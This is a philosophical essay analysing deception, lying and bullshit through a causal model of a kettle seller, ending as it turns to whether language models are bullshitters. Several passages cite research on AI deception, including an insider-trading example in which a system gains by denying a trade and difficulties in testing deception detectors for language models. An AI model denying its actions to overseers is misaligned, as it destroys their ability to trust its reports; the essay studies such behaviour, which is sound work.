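Sahbane and colleagues set three conditions for deception, and the seller meets all of them when the kettle is bad. First, she intentionally causes the customer to buy, because honesty earns her only 0.6 but would also earn 1.0 if customers were certain to buy the bad kettles anyway. Second, the customer falsely believes the kettle is good, since they buy it as they would if they saw it was good, and would not buy it if they saw it was bad. Third, the seller does not believe the kettle is good, because on the behavioural definition she would believe this only if seeing a fault would have changed what she did, and it would not have.

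When the kettle is good, the customer's belief is true. If we compare the seller's policy with honesty, she does not intend the sale either, because an honest seller would have sold that kettle too. She therefore deceives four customers in ten but not the other six, although she follows the same rule with all of them.

Whether the seller deceives a customer depends on which kettle the customer happens to pick up, which may seem wrong. Part of the explanation is that "deceive", unlike "lie", is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a success verb, since it applies only when a false belief results. But the seller with a good kettle also differs from someone who tries to deceive and fails, such as Sartre's Ibbieta, who meant to mislead his interrogators and told them the truth by accident. She did not try to deceive, because honesty would have gained her everything that praising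 the kettle did.

Luck determines whether a driver who never stops at traffic lights runs a red one, but the driver can see the colour and could stop. Similarly, the seller sees the fault before she speaks. Luck plays a larger part for a seller who praises every kettle without looking at any. She deceives customers in the same cases, but she cannot tell which, like Michael, who assured Gertrude that a bridge was safe without knowing anything about it.

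We can instead judge the policy of always praising the kettle by its blameworthiness, which does not depend on which kettle the next customer picks up. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how blameworthy an action is for a bad outcome by how much more probable it makes that outcome than an alternative would, with a reduction if the alternative is costly. The probability that a customer buys a bad kettle is 0.4 if the seller always praises and 0 if the seller is honest, so the policy is blameworthy to degree 0.4 if we ignore the cost of lost sales. Once the seller has seen the kettle, praising it is blameworthy to degree 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is good.

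These probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and say that we should use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading them. By the same reasoning, a seller cannot reduce her blame by not looking. They also cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an action is largely by the agent's state of mind, but judge whether to punish it partly by what it caused. Saying that the seller deceived a particular customer is more like a judgement about punishment, so we would expect it to depend on the kettle.

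We can also call the policy itself deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues' program rejects a policy if it deceives anyone in any setting, so it would reject this one even if only one kettle in a thousand were bad. It would accept the same policy in a shop with no bad kettles, although the seller would praise a bad one just as readily. So whether a policy is deceptive in this sense depends on the shop's stock as well as the seller.

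### What the seller could have done instead

So far the reference policy has been honesty. The table shows what changes if we compare always praising with the seller's other policies.

| Reference policy | What it earns | Intends to sell the good kettles | Intends to sell the bad kettles | Whom she deceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.6 | No | Yes | Buyers of bad kettles |
| Always warning | 0 | Yes | Yes | Buyers of bad kettles |
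| Praising only bad kettles | 0.4 | Yes | No | Nobody |

If the seller always warned buyers, she would sell nothing. Guaranteeing the sales of good kettles would then raise her earnings to 0.6, and guaranteeing the sales of bad ones would raise them to 0.4. Her earnings would reach 1.0 only if both were guaranteed, so relative to always warning, she intends every sale. This doesn't change whom she deceives, because buyers of good kettles still have true beliefs.

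The last row is more worrying. A seller who praised only the bad kettles would already be selling them, so she would need a guarantee only for the good ones. Relative to that policy, always praising involves no intention to sell bad kettles and therefore no deception. Nobody would choose this comparison in practice, but the formal definition allows it, so the modeller has to exclude it for reasons the definition does not supply.

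Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example to argue for including the moral option among the alternatives with which an action is compared. A passer-by can save George, or he can save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes. He values each life at 10 and avoiding damage to the shoes at 10.5, and he subtracts 1 for the effort of any rescue. Saving George is therefore worth 9 to him and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. Comparing this choice with doing nothing shows only that he intends to save George, while comparing it with saving Tom and Jim shows that he also intends to protect his shoes, which is what we most want to know about him. Comparing the seller with an honest one is useful for the same reason, because it shows what she gains by not being honest.

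Using several reference policies at once can remove intentions as well as add them. In another of their examples, Daniel, a philanthropist, chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1. If the only reference policy is doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics. If the reference set also includes the other programme, he intends to support only the schools, because he would switch to that programme if the five schools were certain to get their money anyway.

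Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard this result as a mistake and avoid it by leaving the other programme out. Their definition gives the same result for the seller if the reference set contains both honesty and always warning. If the sales of bad kettles were guaranteed, honesty would be as good for her as always praising, so by this definition she does not intend to sell the good ones. This seems less of a mistake than in Daniel's case, since selling good kettles is not part of why she prefers always praising to honesty. Ward and colleagues require only that some policy in the set meet the conditions. On a natural reading of their definition, always warning meets them, so she intends every sale.

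### The same reasons for a different kettle

Stokke and Fallis's 2025 test is whether a speaker would say the same thing for the same reasons whatever she believed. The result can depend on how we describe a reason. The reference policy partly solves this problem by making explicit what we are asking the speaker to explain.

If we ask the seller why she praised this kettle rather than warning against it, she would say that she wanted to sell it, and she would say the same of every kettle. She is like Louise, who would have talked about rain in Chicago to sell an umbrella whatever she believed about the weather. If we ask why she praises all the kettles rather than only the good ones, her reason concerns only the bad kettles, which she also wants to sell. Stokke and Fallis want to know why the speaker says something at all, so the first question seems closer to what they mean. On that reading,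 the seller bullshits every customer and deceives four in ten of them.

The causal definition also suggests a reason to treat Jerry differently from Louise. If Jerry really were having dinner with his mother, he would miss dinner with Ben whatever he told him. An agent cannot intentionally cause something that would be the same under every policy, so Jerry could not be mentioning his mother in order to stay away. Louise's sale, however, depends on what she tells Tom in both situations. But Jerry also wants to avoid hurting Ben's feelings, and that may depend on giving an excuse, even a true one. The causal definition therefore distinguishes Jerry from Louise with respect to his aim of staying away, but not his aim of sparing Ben's feelings.

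Louise might have been glad to give Tom useful advice if she had had any to give. We can model a seller like this by supposing that she gains an extra 0.5 whenever what she says is true:

- Always praising earns 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3.
- Honesty earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.
- Always warning earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
- Always warning, with every sale guaranteed, earns 1.2.
- Always warning, with every sale guaranteed and the satisfaction of having told the truth about the good kettles, earns 1.5.

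She still praises every kettle. But guaranteeing the sales no longer makes always warning as attractive as always praising, since 1.2 is less than 1.3. We must also guarantee the satisfaction she gets from telling the truth about the good kettles. She therefore praises good kettles partly to tell the truth, but bad ones only to make the sale.

Because her reasons differ, this seller is not a bullshitter by Stokke and Fallis's test, but she says the same words to the same customers as the first seller. She also intends the sales of bad kettles relative to honesty, because guaranteeing those sales would raise honesty's value to 1.5. She therefore deceives the same four customers in ten. In this model, whether a speaker deceives does not depend on whether she is a bullshitter by that test.

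### The seller who saw the fault

Under the behavioural definition of belief, a seller who sees a fault in a kettle and then calls it excellent is not lying, though most people would say she is. On this definition, she believes the kettle is bad only if she would have acted differently on seeing that it was good. She praises good kettles in the same words, so she does not believe this one is bad and cannot be asserting something she believes to be false. For the same reason, she does not meet the traditional definition of deceiving, but she does meet Carson's, which requires only that she not believe what she says.

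A trivial change to her policy would make her a liar. Suppose she called the good kettles "superb" and the bad ones "excellent". Her choice of word would then depend on the fault, and whenever she said "excellent" she would count as believing that the kettle was bad. Customers who did not notice the difference would be no better informed than before. It is hard to accept that she lies when she distinguishes between kettles in this way but not when she is completely indifferent.

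The problem is that the seller makes only one decision in the model, and it does not depend on what she has seen. We can fix this by adding a decision that does. Suppose she also chooses whether to buy the kettle for her own kitchen, where a good one is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth −1. She buys it if it is good and doesn't if it is bad. When it is bad, she acts as though she had observed that it is bad, and she would have acted differently had she observed that it was good. She therefore believes it is bad, and calling it excellent is a lie. This change does not affect the earlier verdicts on whom she deceives.

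This way of reading beliefs fits *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this approach, a system believes something insofar as treating the system as an agent with that belief helps us predict what it does. Knowing what the seller thinks of a kettle helps us predict whether she will take it home, though not what she will tell a customer.

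However, a single extra decision is not enough if the seller has never looked at the kettle. At the values above, buying it for herself is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she buys it. She would not have bought it if she had seen a fault, so the definition implies that she believes it is good, which would make her praise sincere and not deceptive. But if a bad kettle were worth −2 to her instead of −1, buying it would be worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so she would not buy it. The definition would then imply that she believes it is bad and that her praise is a lie, even though she has the same information about the kettle in both cases.

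A better repair is to look at the seller's choices over a range of costs and benefits. A seller who has seen the fault will refuse to buy the kettle across the whole range, while one who has not looked will buy it for some costs and benefits but not others. If belief requires the same choice throughout the range, only the first seller has a belief about the kettle. We still have to decide how wide the range should be, because if it is wide enough, only people who are certain will count as believing anything.

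The same repair helps with a seller who has not checked the kettle but would have warned the customer if she had seen a fault. If we judge her by her sales talk alone, she believes the kettle is good, because she acts as though it is and would have acted differently if she had seen that it was bad. This credits her with a belief when she is guessing. If we judge her by the wider range of decisions, she has no belief about whether the kettle is good, so she can deceive a customer about it, as Michael deceives Gertrude about the bridge.

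We also have to look at decisions in which the speaker has no reason to pretend. A seller who praises a bad kettle might buy one in front of a customer to make the praise more convincing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a similar problem in testing language models. When researchers change a scenario to find out what a model believes, they can't easily tell whether they have changed its beliefs, prompted it to play a role, or given it an incentive to mislead.

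### Intending the decision, the belief or the mistake

Sahbane and colleagues require the deceiver to intend what the hearer does, while Carson requires the deceiver to intend what the hearer believes. A stronger definition would require the deceiver to intend that the hearer be mistaken. The traditional definition, "intentionally causing someone to have a false belief", could mean that the deceiver intends the belief to be false, or only that the deceiver intends a belief that is in fact false. Carson avoids this ambiguity by saying that the deceiver intentionally causes someone to believe p, where p is false.

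We can compare the first two requirements by adding the customer's belief to the diagram, between the seller's statement and the purchase. Suppose that customers buy a kettle exactly when they believe it is good. When honesty is the alternative, guaranteeing either the belief or the purchase in the bad cases raises its value to 1.0. Since each is enough by itself, the seller intends both, and the two requirements give the same result.

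The two definitions can disagree when praise does more than convince customers. Suppose customers buy a kettle when the seller has flattered their taste, unless they believe the kettle is bad. Praising the kettle flatters them and also convinces them that it is good, while silence does neither. Compared with saying nothing, the seller intends to flatter them and to make the sale. She does not intend them to believe the praise, because flattered customers with no opinion about the kettle would buy it too. When the kettle is bad, she therefore deceives them on Sahbane and colleagues' definition but not on Carson's.

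The difference disappears if we compare her with a seller who honestly warns about bad kettles. Customers who heard the warning would not buy however flattered they felt, so making the sale would require guaranteeing both that they felt flattered and that they believed the kettle was good. She therefore intends the belief relative to honesty. This is another reason to use honesty as the reference policy when asking whether someone deceives. Otherwise, a seller who knew about the fault could avoid the charge of deception by pointing out that charm alone would have made the sale.

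The seller does not meet the strongest requirement under either comparison. No arrow runs from what she says to whether the kettle is good, so its quality is the same under every policy and she cannot intentionally cause it to be bad. We could add a variable for whether the customer is mistaken. Her words affect that variable, but no arrow runs from it to her gain, because she earns the same whether or not the customer is mistaken. Ward and colleagues' theorem about paths therefore implies that she does not intend the mistake.

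If deception required intending the mistake, Jerry and Louise would not be deceivers either. Only Augustine's real liars, who want the hearer to be wrong, would qualify. For example, a rival might praise the shop's bad kettles because disappointed customers will go elsewhere. The rival's gain depends on the customer being mistaken. Few people would restrict "deceive" to cases like this.

The modeller's choice of variables determines whether the model separates the belief from the mistake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the person and for the person's death, someone who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the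 death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that one variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing them.

By that standard, the seller's model should have separate variables. She can easily imagine a customer believing her praise without being mistaken, since this happens with six customers in ten. When the kettle is bad, she can't make the customer believe her without making them mistaken, but the mistake is still an unavoidable consequence of what she wants rather than something she wants.

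### Beliefs that the speaker foresees

Suppose the shop pays an assistant 1 for each kettle praised, whether or not anyone buys it. The assistant praises them all, earns 1.0 per customer, as the seller did, and leaves the same four customers in ten with false beliefs. But the customer's belief and decision do not affect the assistant's pay. The assistant therefore intends neither, and so deceives nobody under Carson's definition or Sahbane and colleagues', even after seeing the faults.

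Shkolnikov similarly distinguishes favouring a false statement from favouring it because misleading someone brings an advantage. In the insider-trading example, a system that has traded gains by denying it, but a system that has not traded gains nothing by falsely saying that it did. A preference for the first falsehood over the second is therefore some evidence that the advantage matters to the system. But the assistant also makes only the profitable kind of false statement, praising bad kettles and never warning against good ones, even though it gains nothing from the customer's mistake. Shkolnikov's stronger standard is whether the preference changes with the advantage of misleading the hearer. If customers stopped listening, the seller would have no reason to keep praising kettles, but the assistant would continue for the pay.

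The shop's owner may still be deceiving customers through the assistant. Shkolnikov uses the comparison of a person who reads out a misleading script, where the strategy comes from the script and not from the reader. Starace and colleagues assess intent at the level of design, by asking whether someone built an algorithm in a certain way in order to cause an outcome. If the owner pays for praise because customers believe it and buy, the owner intends both the belief and the sale.

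Like the assistant, the orator who tells the cherry-tree story gains nothing if the crowd believes it. She wants them to think she is patriotic. Their belief about Washington is a side effect, even if she foresees it, like the destruction of Alice's car when Bob set fire to his garage. So on Carson's definition, she does not deceive them about the cherry tree.

Sahbane and colleagues' definition applies less clearly to this speaker. The decision she wants from the crowd is to applaud. If they would have applauded just as loudly on learning that her story about Washington was false, their applause does not show that they believe it, and she does not deceive them about it. If some of them would have stopped clapping, those people count as believing the story, and she deceives them about Washington even if she was thinking only about her own reputation. This result is not unreasonable, because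 their applause depends on their not knowing that the story is false.

Some philosophers think foreseeing a false belief, without aiming at it, can be enough for deception. In criminal law, *direct* intent covers what a person wants to bring about, while *indirect* or *oblique* intent also covers side effects that are almost certain to follow. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, argues that many supposed examples of lying without an intention to deceive do involve deceptive intentions, some of them oblique. Sneddon (2024), in *Lying and oblique intention*, replies that Krstić is wrong about both the examples and the notion of oblique intention.

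Part of this dispute concerns "indifferent lies", in which the speaker says something she believes to be false but does not really care whether the hearer believes it. The orator's story is a good example. In *No need for an intention to deceive?*, Rutschmann and Wiegmann (2017) tested indifferent lies in experiments alongside lies that everyone recognises as lies. Krstić's earlier paper *On the nature of indifferent lies, a reply to Rutschmann and Wiegmann* argues that such statements either are intended to deceive or are not genuine assertions and therefore not lies.

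Wiegmann and Rutschmann (2020), in *Intending to deceive versus deceiving intentionally in indifferent lies*, presented a new example to 268 people. Most said that the speaker had deceived the hearer intentionally, but most also denied that she had intended to deceive. If these answers reflect ordinary usage, people sometimes say that a speaker "deceived intentionally" when she did not aim to produce the hearer's belief. Ward and colleagues' term "intentionally cause" is narrower and closer to what the participants denied. The experiment used only one new story, so it does not show how people would judge the assistant or the seller.

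Counting every foreseen side effect as intended would make deception too common. A lecturer with several hundred students can be almost certain that some will misunderstand a correct explanation and form a false belief, but she does not deceive them. Someone who accepts oblique intentions can answer that the lecturer believes what she says and the orator does not. But this answer relies heavily on the orator's disbelief, so it would not help classify an orator who had no idea whether the story was true and was just as sure that the crowd would believe it.

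Another option is to leave intention out. *AI Deception* (2025) uses a functional definition, on which deception occurs if a signal systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This covers the seller who praises every kettle. It also covers the shop, but not the assistant, who gains nothing from the sale. However, it includes a sincere seller with poor eyesight who regularly mistakes bad kettles for good ones and profits from the error. *AI Deception* offers the definition as a way to detect deception without assuming mental states and as a complement to accounts based on intention. As an account of what it is to deceive someone, it has the disadvantage of counting regular, profitable honest mistakes as deception.

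Each row of the table applies these definitions to one occasion. The kettle is bad in every row except the second, and the hearer always believes what the speaker says. The reference policy for the sellers is honesty, which means that a seller who has not looked at the kettle looks first. The verdicts rely on the repaired account of belief, so a seller who has seen a fault believes that the kettle is bad. The second column shows whether the speaker lies, and the remaining columns show whether the speaker deceives the hearer under each requirement. "If assertion is enough" means that the speaker lies only if lying does not require an intention to be believed.

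| Speaker | Lies | Must intend the hearer's decision | Must intend the hearer's belief | Must intend the mistake | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller who saw the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same seller with a good kettle | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seller who never looked and would have praised it anyway | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sincere seller who mistook it for a good one | No | No | No | No | If such mistakes are regular |
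| Assistant paid for praise, who saw the fault | If assertion is enough | No | No | No | No |
| Orator, about the cherry tree | If assertion is enough | If the applause depends on the story | No | No | If the applause depends on the story |
| Rival who wants disappointed customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

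## Deceiving someone about what the speaker is doing

If a seller praises every kettle and a customer buys a good one, the customer has a true belief about the kettle but may still be wrong about what the seller is doing. Frankfurt claimed that bullshitters always try to deceive people about their enterprise, meaning what they are really doing when they speak. We can test this claim by adding the enterprise to the causal model of the shop. The calculations, like the original example, do not come from the literature.

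### Whether the words depend on the kettle

Suppose the seller decides each morning how she will talk to customers that day. Her decision sets a new variable, which is "yes" if she would warn a customer about a bad kettle and "no" if she would praise it. This variable and the kettle's quality determine what she says. Recording only whether her words vary with the kettle's quality would not be enough, because a seller who calls good kettles "superb" and bad ones "excellent" varies her words without warning anybody.

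As before, six kettles in ten are good. Suppose that, after paying, a customer gains 1 from a good kettle and loses 2 from a bad one. Buying without any information is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, so customers buy only if they trust the seller's praise. Those who buy act as though they had learned that she would have warned them about a bad kettle, and they would not have bought if they had learned that she wouldn't. On the behavioural definition, they therefore believe that she would have warned them. If she praises every kettle, all of them are wrong about this, including the six in ten whose kettles are good.

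Now suppose a delivery happens to contain only good kettles and the seller praises them without looking. Everything she says is true, so her customers aren't wrong about the kettles, but they are still wrong about what she is doing. She may gain from this even though she never sells a bad kettle. If checking a kettle takes time and trouble worth 0.1 to her, she earns 1.0 per customer by not checking and 0.9 by checking. In *Bullshit in Politics Pays*, Gibbons gives a similar explanation of why politicians bullshit. Finding out the truth about a complicated policy takes much more work than seeming to care about the truth.

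The new variable covers only part of what Frankfurt meant by an enterprise. It covers the lack of interest in truth that he thought bullshitters in particular hide, but not other hidden motives. For example, an honest seller who hides that she earns commission misleads customers about why she is talking to them, but she would still warn them about a bad kettle.

### Creating trust and exploiting it

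To deceive customers about herself, the seller must also intend to mislead them about herself. Suppose some customers assume that shop staff give honest advice, whatever the seller's manner. Others are wary, and trust only a seller who speaks confidently, as though she had tested every kettle on the shelf. She never says that she has, so nobody can later accuse her of lying about it. Reitsma gives tone a similar role, suggesting that someone who lies about having twenty dollars is also bullshitting if he uses an ingratiating tone to seem sincere.

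The seller's morning decision now covers both her tone and what she will praise. The table shows what she earns per customer.

| Seller's policy | Trusting customers | Wary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, praises everything | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain, praises everything | 1.0 | 0 |
| Confident, honest | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plain, honest | 0.6 | 0 |

With wary customers, the seller does best by praising every kettle confidently. Praising every kettle in a plain tone would earn her nothing, but it would earn 1.0 if these customers were certain to trust her anyway. If only those with good kettles were certain to trust her, it would earn 0.6, which is still less than confident praise earns. So she intends all of them to trust her, that is, to believe that she would warn them about a bad kettle. That belief is false, and she does not hold it herself. She therefore deceives every wary customer about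 what she is doing, even on Carson's definition, which requires her to intend the belief. The same is true if every kettle in the shop is good.

She is also more responsible for this mistake than for a mistake about a kettle, because she decides whether to warn people but cannot make a kettle bad by what she says. If she were plain and honest instead, she would earn nothing from wary customers. Guaranteeing their trust would raise those earnings only to 0.6, and reaching 1.0 would also require guaranteeing that she praised the bad kettles. Relative to that honest policy, she intends both the trust and the praise that makes it misplaced, although she gains nothing from the mistake itself.

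Trusting customers trust her under all four policies, so by Ward and colleagues' rule about outcomes that are the same under every policy, she does not intend their trust. On Carson's definition, she exploits a false belief about herself but does not deceive anyone about it. Sahbane and colleagues require only that she intend the customer's decision. If we compare her with an honest seller, she intends to sell the bad kettles, so on their definition she deceives four customers in ten about what she is doing as well as about the kettle. The other six are just as wrong about her, but an honest seller would have sold them the same kettles. They count as deceived only if we compare her with a seller who says nothing and sells nothing. Frankfurt needs that comparison because he means his claim to cover true bullshit as well as false.

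So far, the seller has not had the option of telling customers that she praises everything. If she told them, even trusting customers would stop buying and she would earn nothing. If their trust were guaranteed despite the confession, she would earn 1.0. Compared with confessing, she therefore does intend their trust, because she keeps it by not telling them. Whether someone who exploits trust also intends it depends on whether confessing is one of their alternatives. It seems fair to include it for a doctor or a financial adviser, who has a duty to tell clients how they arrive at their advice, but it is less clear that a shop assistant has such a duty.

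Two examples that *The Wrong of Bullshit* uses to argue that bullshit can be justified also illustrate the difference. An undercover agent has to pass herself off as an expert in a field she knows nothing about. Like the confident seller, she must create the trust she needs. In the other example, a father comforts his daughter after her dog dies by telling her about an afterlife, though he thinks nobody can know whether there is one. She presumably trusts him already, so he only has to avoid telling her that he is making it up.

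The article also raises a difficulty for Frankfurt, who fears that habitual bullshitters lose track of reality. If they do, they may no longer notice their own indifference and so cannot be trying to hide it. On his fuller account, the worst offenders would then stop being bullshitters. Similarly, under the causal definition, a seller who sincerely thinks she would notice and mention a fault, but never does, does not deceive her customers about this, because she shares their false belief about her.

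### When the hearer knows

Suppose customers find out that the seller praises everything. Buying is worth −0.2 to them, so they ignore her and don't buy. Nothing she says can now affect that decision, so she does not intend to influence it and deceives nobody. If she keeps praising kettles out of habit, she is as indifferent to the truth as before, but she no longer misleads anyone about what she is doing.

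Her words can still have an effect when customers know her policy. Suppose that a bad kettle is worth −1 to them instead of −2. Buying without information is now worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so they buy any kettle she praises, even though they know she praises them all. They would not buy one she warned them about, because a warning would lose her a sale and she would have no reason to give a false one. Always praising therefore still earns her 1.0 and honesty still earns her 0.6. She intends to avoid the lost sale that a warning would bring, just as a weak signaller in the war game defends because retreating would invite an attack. Customers know exactly what she is doing, so she speaks with indifference to the truth and intends an effect, but does not deceive them about her enterprise.

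It is harder to say whether she deceives them about the kettle. On the simple behavioural definition, customers who buy bad kettles believe the kettles are good, because they would not have bought them if they had seen the fault. But they know that four in ten praised kettles are bad, and they would not have bought one if a bad kettle had been worth −2. If belief requires making the same choice over a range of costs and benefits, they have no belief about the kettle and are only gambling. This seems the better description, though she has still kept something from them that they would have wanted to know.

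Someone who knows a speaker's policy can still end up with a false belief. In Sahbane and colleagues' guessing game, the signaller reports a wrong number one time in ten. A target who knows this still does best to believe every report, because that makes the guess right nine times in ten, compared with one time in three for a random guess. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, similarly finds that lying and deception can occur in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Sobel's definition of lying depends only on the accepted meanings of messages, while deception also depends on how the audience interprets them. Under these definitions, a seller who has seen a fault can lie to a customer who ignores her, but cannot deceive that customer.

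Poker depends on bluffs of this kind. Players know that their opponents sometimes bet heavily on weak hands, but a heavy bet can still make them fold. Reitsma says that the players have agreed to suspend the usual expectation of truthfulness, which is why nobody complains about a bluff. A bluffer may deceive the others about the cards, but they all know they are playing a game that allows bluffing.

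### Advertising that nobody takes literally

Puffery is exaggerated praise in advertising that customers are not supposed to take literally, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world. It seems to be a counterexample to Frankfurt's claim, since its writers don't care whether it is true and most readers know this.

*Bullshit Advertising* argues that a company that plays the recorded message "your call is important to us" isn't lying, because nobody there is thinking that callers don't matter and telling them that they do. The company cares only about the impression the message makes. The essay defines bullshitting as asserting something while letting another interest override an impartial interest in the truth. The speaker must have no good excuse for this and must not explicitly assert something they believe to be false. This definition doesn't require the speaker to hide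 anything.

Most callers must realise that everyone hears the same recording, so it is unlikely to deceive them about whether the company assessed the importance of their call. It may still keep them on the line, perhaps because silence would make them think they had been cut off. If so, the message works as intended without anyone believing it. But if some callers would hang up if they learned that everyone hears it, they are relying on a false belief about what the company is doing.

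The same test applies to a car salesman in the essay who says he has the best deals in town but has no idea whether he does. A customer is wrong about what the salesman is doing if she thinks he has compared prices, but not if she takes the claim as sales patter. Donald Trump's 1987 book *The Art of the Deal* calls such exaggeration "truthful hyperbole" and describes it as innocent and a very effective form of promotion. It could be both if it attracts buyers by making a building seem exciting. If it attracts them because they take the claims as information, it is effective only because it misleads them. Puffery is therefore a counterexample to Frankfurt only when the audience would act the same way knowing that the advertiser would have made the claim whether or not it was true.

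### Politicians who do not hide it

Kenyon and Saul, in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, reject Frankfurt's claim outright. They define bullshit as speech by someone who is indifferent to whether it gives an audience a basis for believing truths, and hold that a speaker can bullshit without hiding this indifference. For example, Trump told Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau that the United States had a trade deficit with Canada, and later said in a speech that he had no idea at the time whether this was true. Quassim Cassam thinks Trump was presumably trying to convince Trudeau. Kenyon and Saul reply that any leader would have come to the meeting knowing the trade figures, and that Trump must have realised this.

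Kenyon and Saul's other main example is Boris Johnson, who told an interviewer during his campaign to become prime minister that he relaxed by turning wine crates into model buses and painting happy passengers on them. Hardly anyone seems to have believed him, and he had no obvious need to invent a hobby. Kenyon and Saul say that audiences may enjoy such talk because it is entertaining or audacious, which could help explain why people tolerate bullshit more readily than lies.

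Kenyon and Saul also describe a more aggressive use of open bullshit, the power move. After weather officials contradicted Trump's claims about a hurricane, he displayed an official map on which someone had obviously extended the storm's path with a marker pen. Kenyon and Saul interpret this as a way of showing the audience that he didn't need to bother deceiving them. If they are right, he intended people to have a true belief about what he was doing, because the display would have been pointless if the audience had thought he cared about accuracy. Frankfurt, by contrast, says a bullshitter must be trying to deceive people about what he is doing. But a clumsy attempt to deceive would have looked much the same as a power move. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether he would still have shown the map if everyone had been certain to think it was genuine.

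Frankfurt could refuse to call these cases bullshit, just as he excludes bull sessions. But Trudeau, unlike the friends in a bull session, had not agreed to suspend the usual expectations. He was entitled to expect Trump to care about the truth, even if he did not predict that Trump would. A speaker can violate such an entitlement openly, so it seems reasonable to count this as bullshit and give up the claim that bullshitters always try to deceive people about what they are doing.

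Less convincingly, Kenyon and Saul also see a tension between Frankfurt's remark that everyone knows there is a great deal of bullshit and his view that bullshitters must conceal what they are doing. But people can know that bullshit is common without recognizing it when they hear it, just as they can know that there are many pickpockets about without noticing the one beside them.

The same words can also deceive one audience and not another. Kenyon and Saul suggest that Trump may have wanted his supporters to believe in the trade deficit even though he had no hope of convincing Trudeau. They call the remark a different sort of lie for each audience, which does not fit well with their own statement that he had no idea whether it was true. But their point about audiences does not depend on calling it a lie. The causal definition allows for this difference between audiences, because each hearer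 has their own beliefs and makes their own decisions, and the speaker may intend to affect only some hearers.

Gibbons adds that politicians can often bullshit safely because their supporters either don't know about it or don't care. Under the causal definition, a politician may be deceiving supporters who don't know and would withdraw their support if they did, because they believe that the politician cares about the truth. For those who would support the politician anyway, their support is not evidence that they believe this. The politician may therefore not be deceiving them about what the politician is doing, even when trying hard to seem well informed.

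### The cost to the speaker's credibility

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, keeps Frankfurt's condition that bullshitters hide their indifference, and asks how discovery affects their credibility. Webber distinguishes what speakers assert from what they only imply. When the television interviewer Jeremy Paxman asked the politician Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times, Howard avoided answering each time. Viewers could see that he was trying to mislead them but was unwilling to lie. This damaged their trust in what he implied, but left their trust in what he asserted intact, or perhaps even stronger. People can still get information from such a speaker by asking direct questions. Someone they have caught lying is much less useful, because they can no longer rely on what that person asserts or implies.

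Webber argues that we have reason to condemn bullshit assertions less harshly than lies but more harshly than misleading implications. People assume that speakers assert only what they believe to be true, and that they don't assert what they believe to be false. Someone who asserts something without having any opinion about it violates only the first assumption. If speakers assert only truths but imply something they have no opinion about, Webber treats this as no worse than ordinary misleading. The ranking concerns credibility alone, and other considerations can outweigh it. For example, Webber says that bullshit medical advice is worse than a lie that keeps a party a surprise.

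The kettle example supports this ranking for one kind of speaker. Suppose a seller inspects half of the kettles, chosen at random, and warns customers about any faults she finds. She praises all the others, including those she has not inspected. Out of every ten kettles, she praises six good ones and two bad ones, so a praised kettle has a 75 per cent chance of being good. If a good kettle is worth 1 and a bad one −2, buying a praised kettle is worth 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 on average. Customers who know her policy should still buy, because they can rely on her not to praise a kettle she knows is bad.

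Customers cannot rely on this with a seller who is indifferent to the truth, since she would praise a kettle even if she had seen it leak. After her praise, the chance that a kettle is good is still 60 per cent, just as it is after praise from a seller who inspects every kettle and lies about the bad ones. Webber deliberately considers only speakers who have no opinion, on the grounds that anyone who asserts what they disbelieve is a liar. But once customers learn that a seller would say the same thing whatever she believed, they have no more reason to trust her than a liar, even if she has never told a lie. Indifferent speech therefore belongs between lying and misleading only if the speaker would not say what they believed to be false.

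Webber suggests challenging a suspected bullshitter by asking whether they believe what they have just said. Saying "Bullshit!" is a ruder way to ask. A speaker who has no opinion and is unwilling to lie will have to back down. The indifferent seller will probably say that she does believe it, and if she has no opinion about the kettle, that is a lie about what she believes.

Reitsma gives a reason to rank misleading differently. People who only insinuate something false can truthfully say that they never said it, so they are harder to expose than liars. If we should punish offences more severely when they are harder to prove, misleading might deserve the harsher response. Webber would presumably answer that a direct question usually settles the matter, as it nearly did with Howard. This works in an interview, but people reading a billboard cannot question whoever wrote it.

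Webber's argument also assumes that people trust a speaker less once they have found him out. Kenyon and Saul cite an April 2021 poll in which 66 per cent of Republicans said they trusted Trump for medical advice about COVID-19. Some may have been expressing loyalty rather than belief. Kenyon and Saul suggest that trust can also mean thinking that someone is on your side, and that supporters may enjoy open bullshit when they see it as aimed at their opponents. Such a speaker may lose credibility only with people who had already stopped believing him.

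## Whether language models are bullshitters

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its answers by repeating this prediction. Commentators were calling ChatGPT a bullshitter within weeks of its release in November 2022. In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued for this claim in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a paper in the journal Ethics and Information Technology. Much of the later debate consists of replies to it.

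### The argument of 2024

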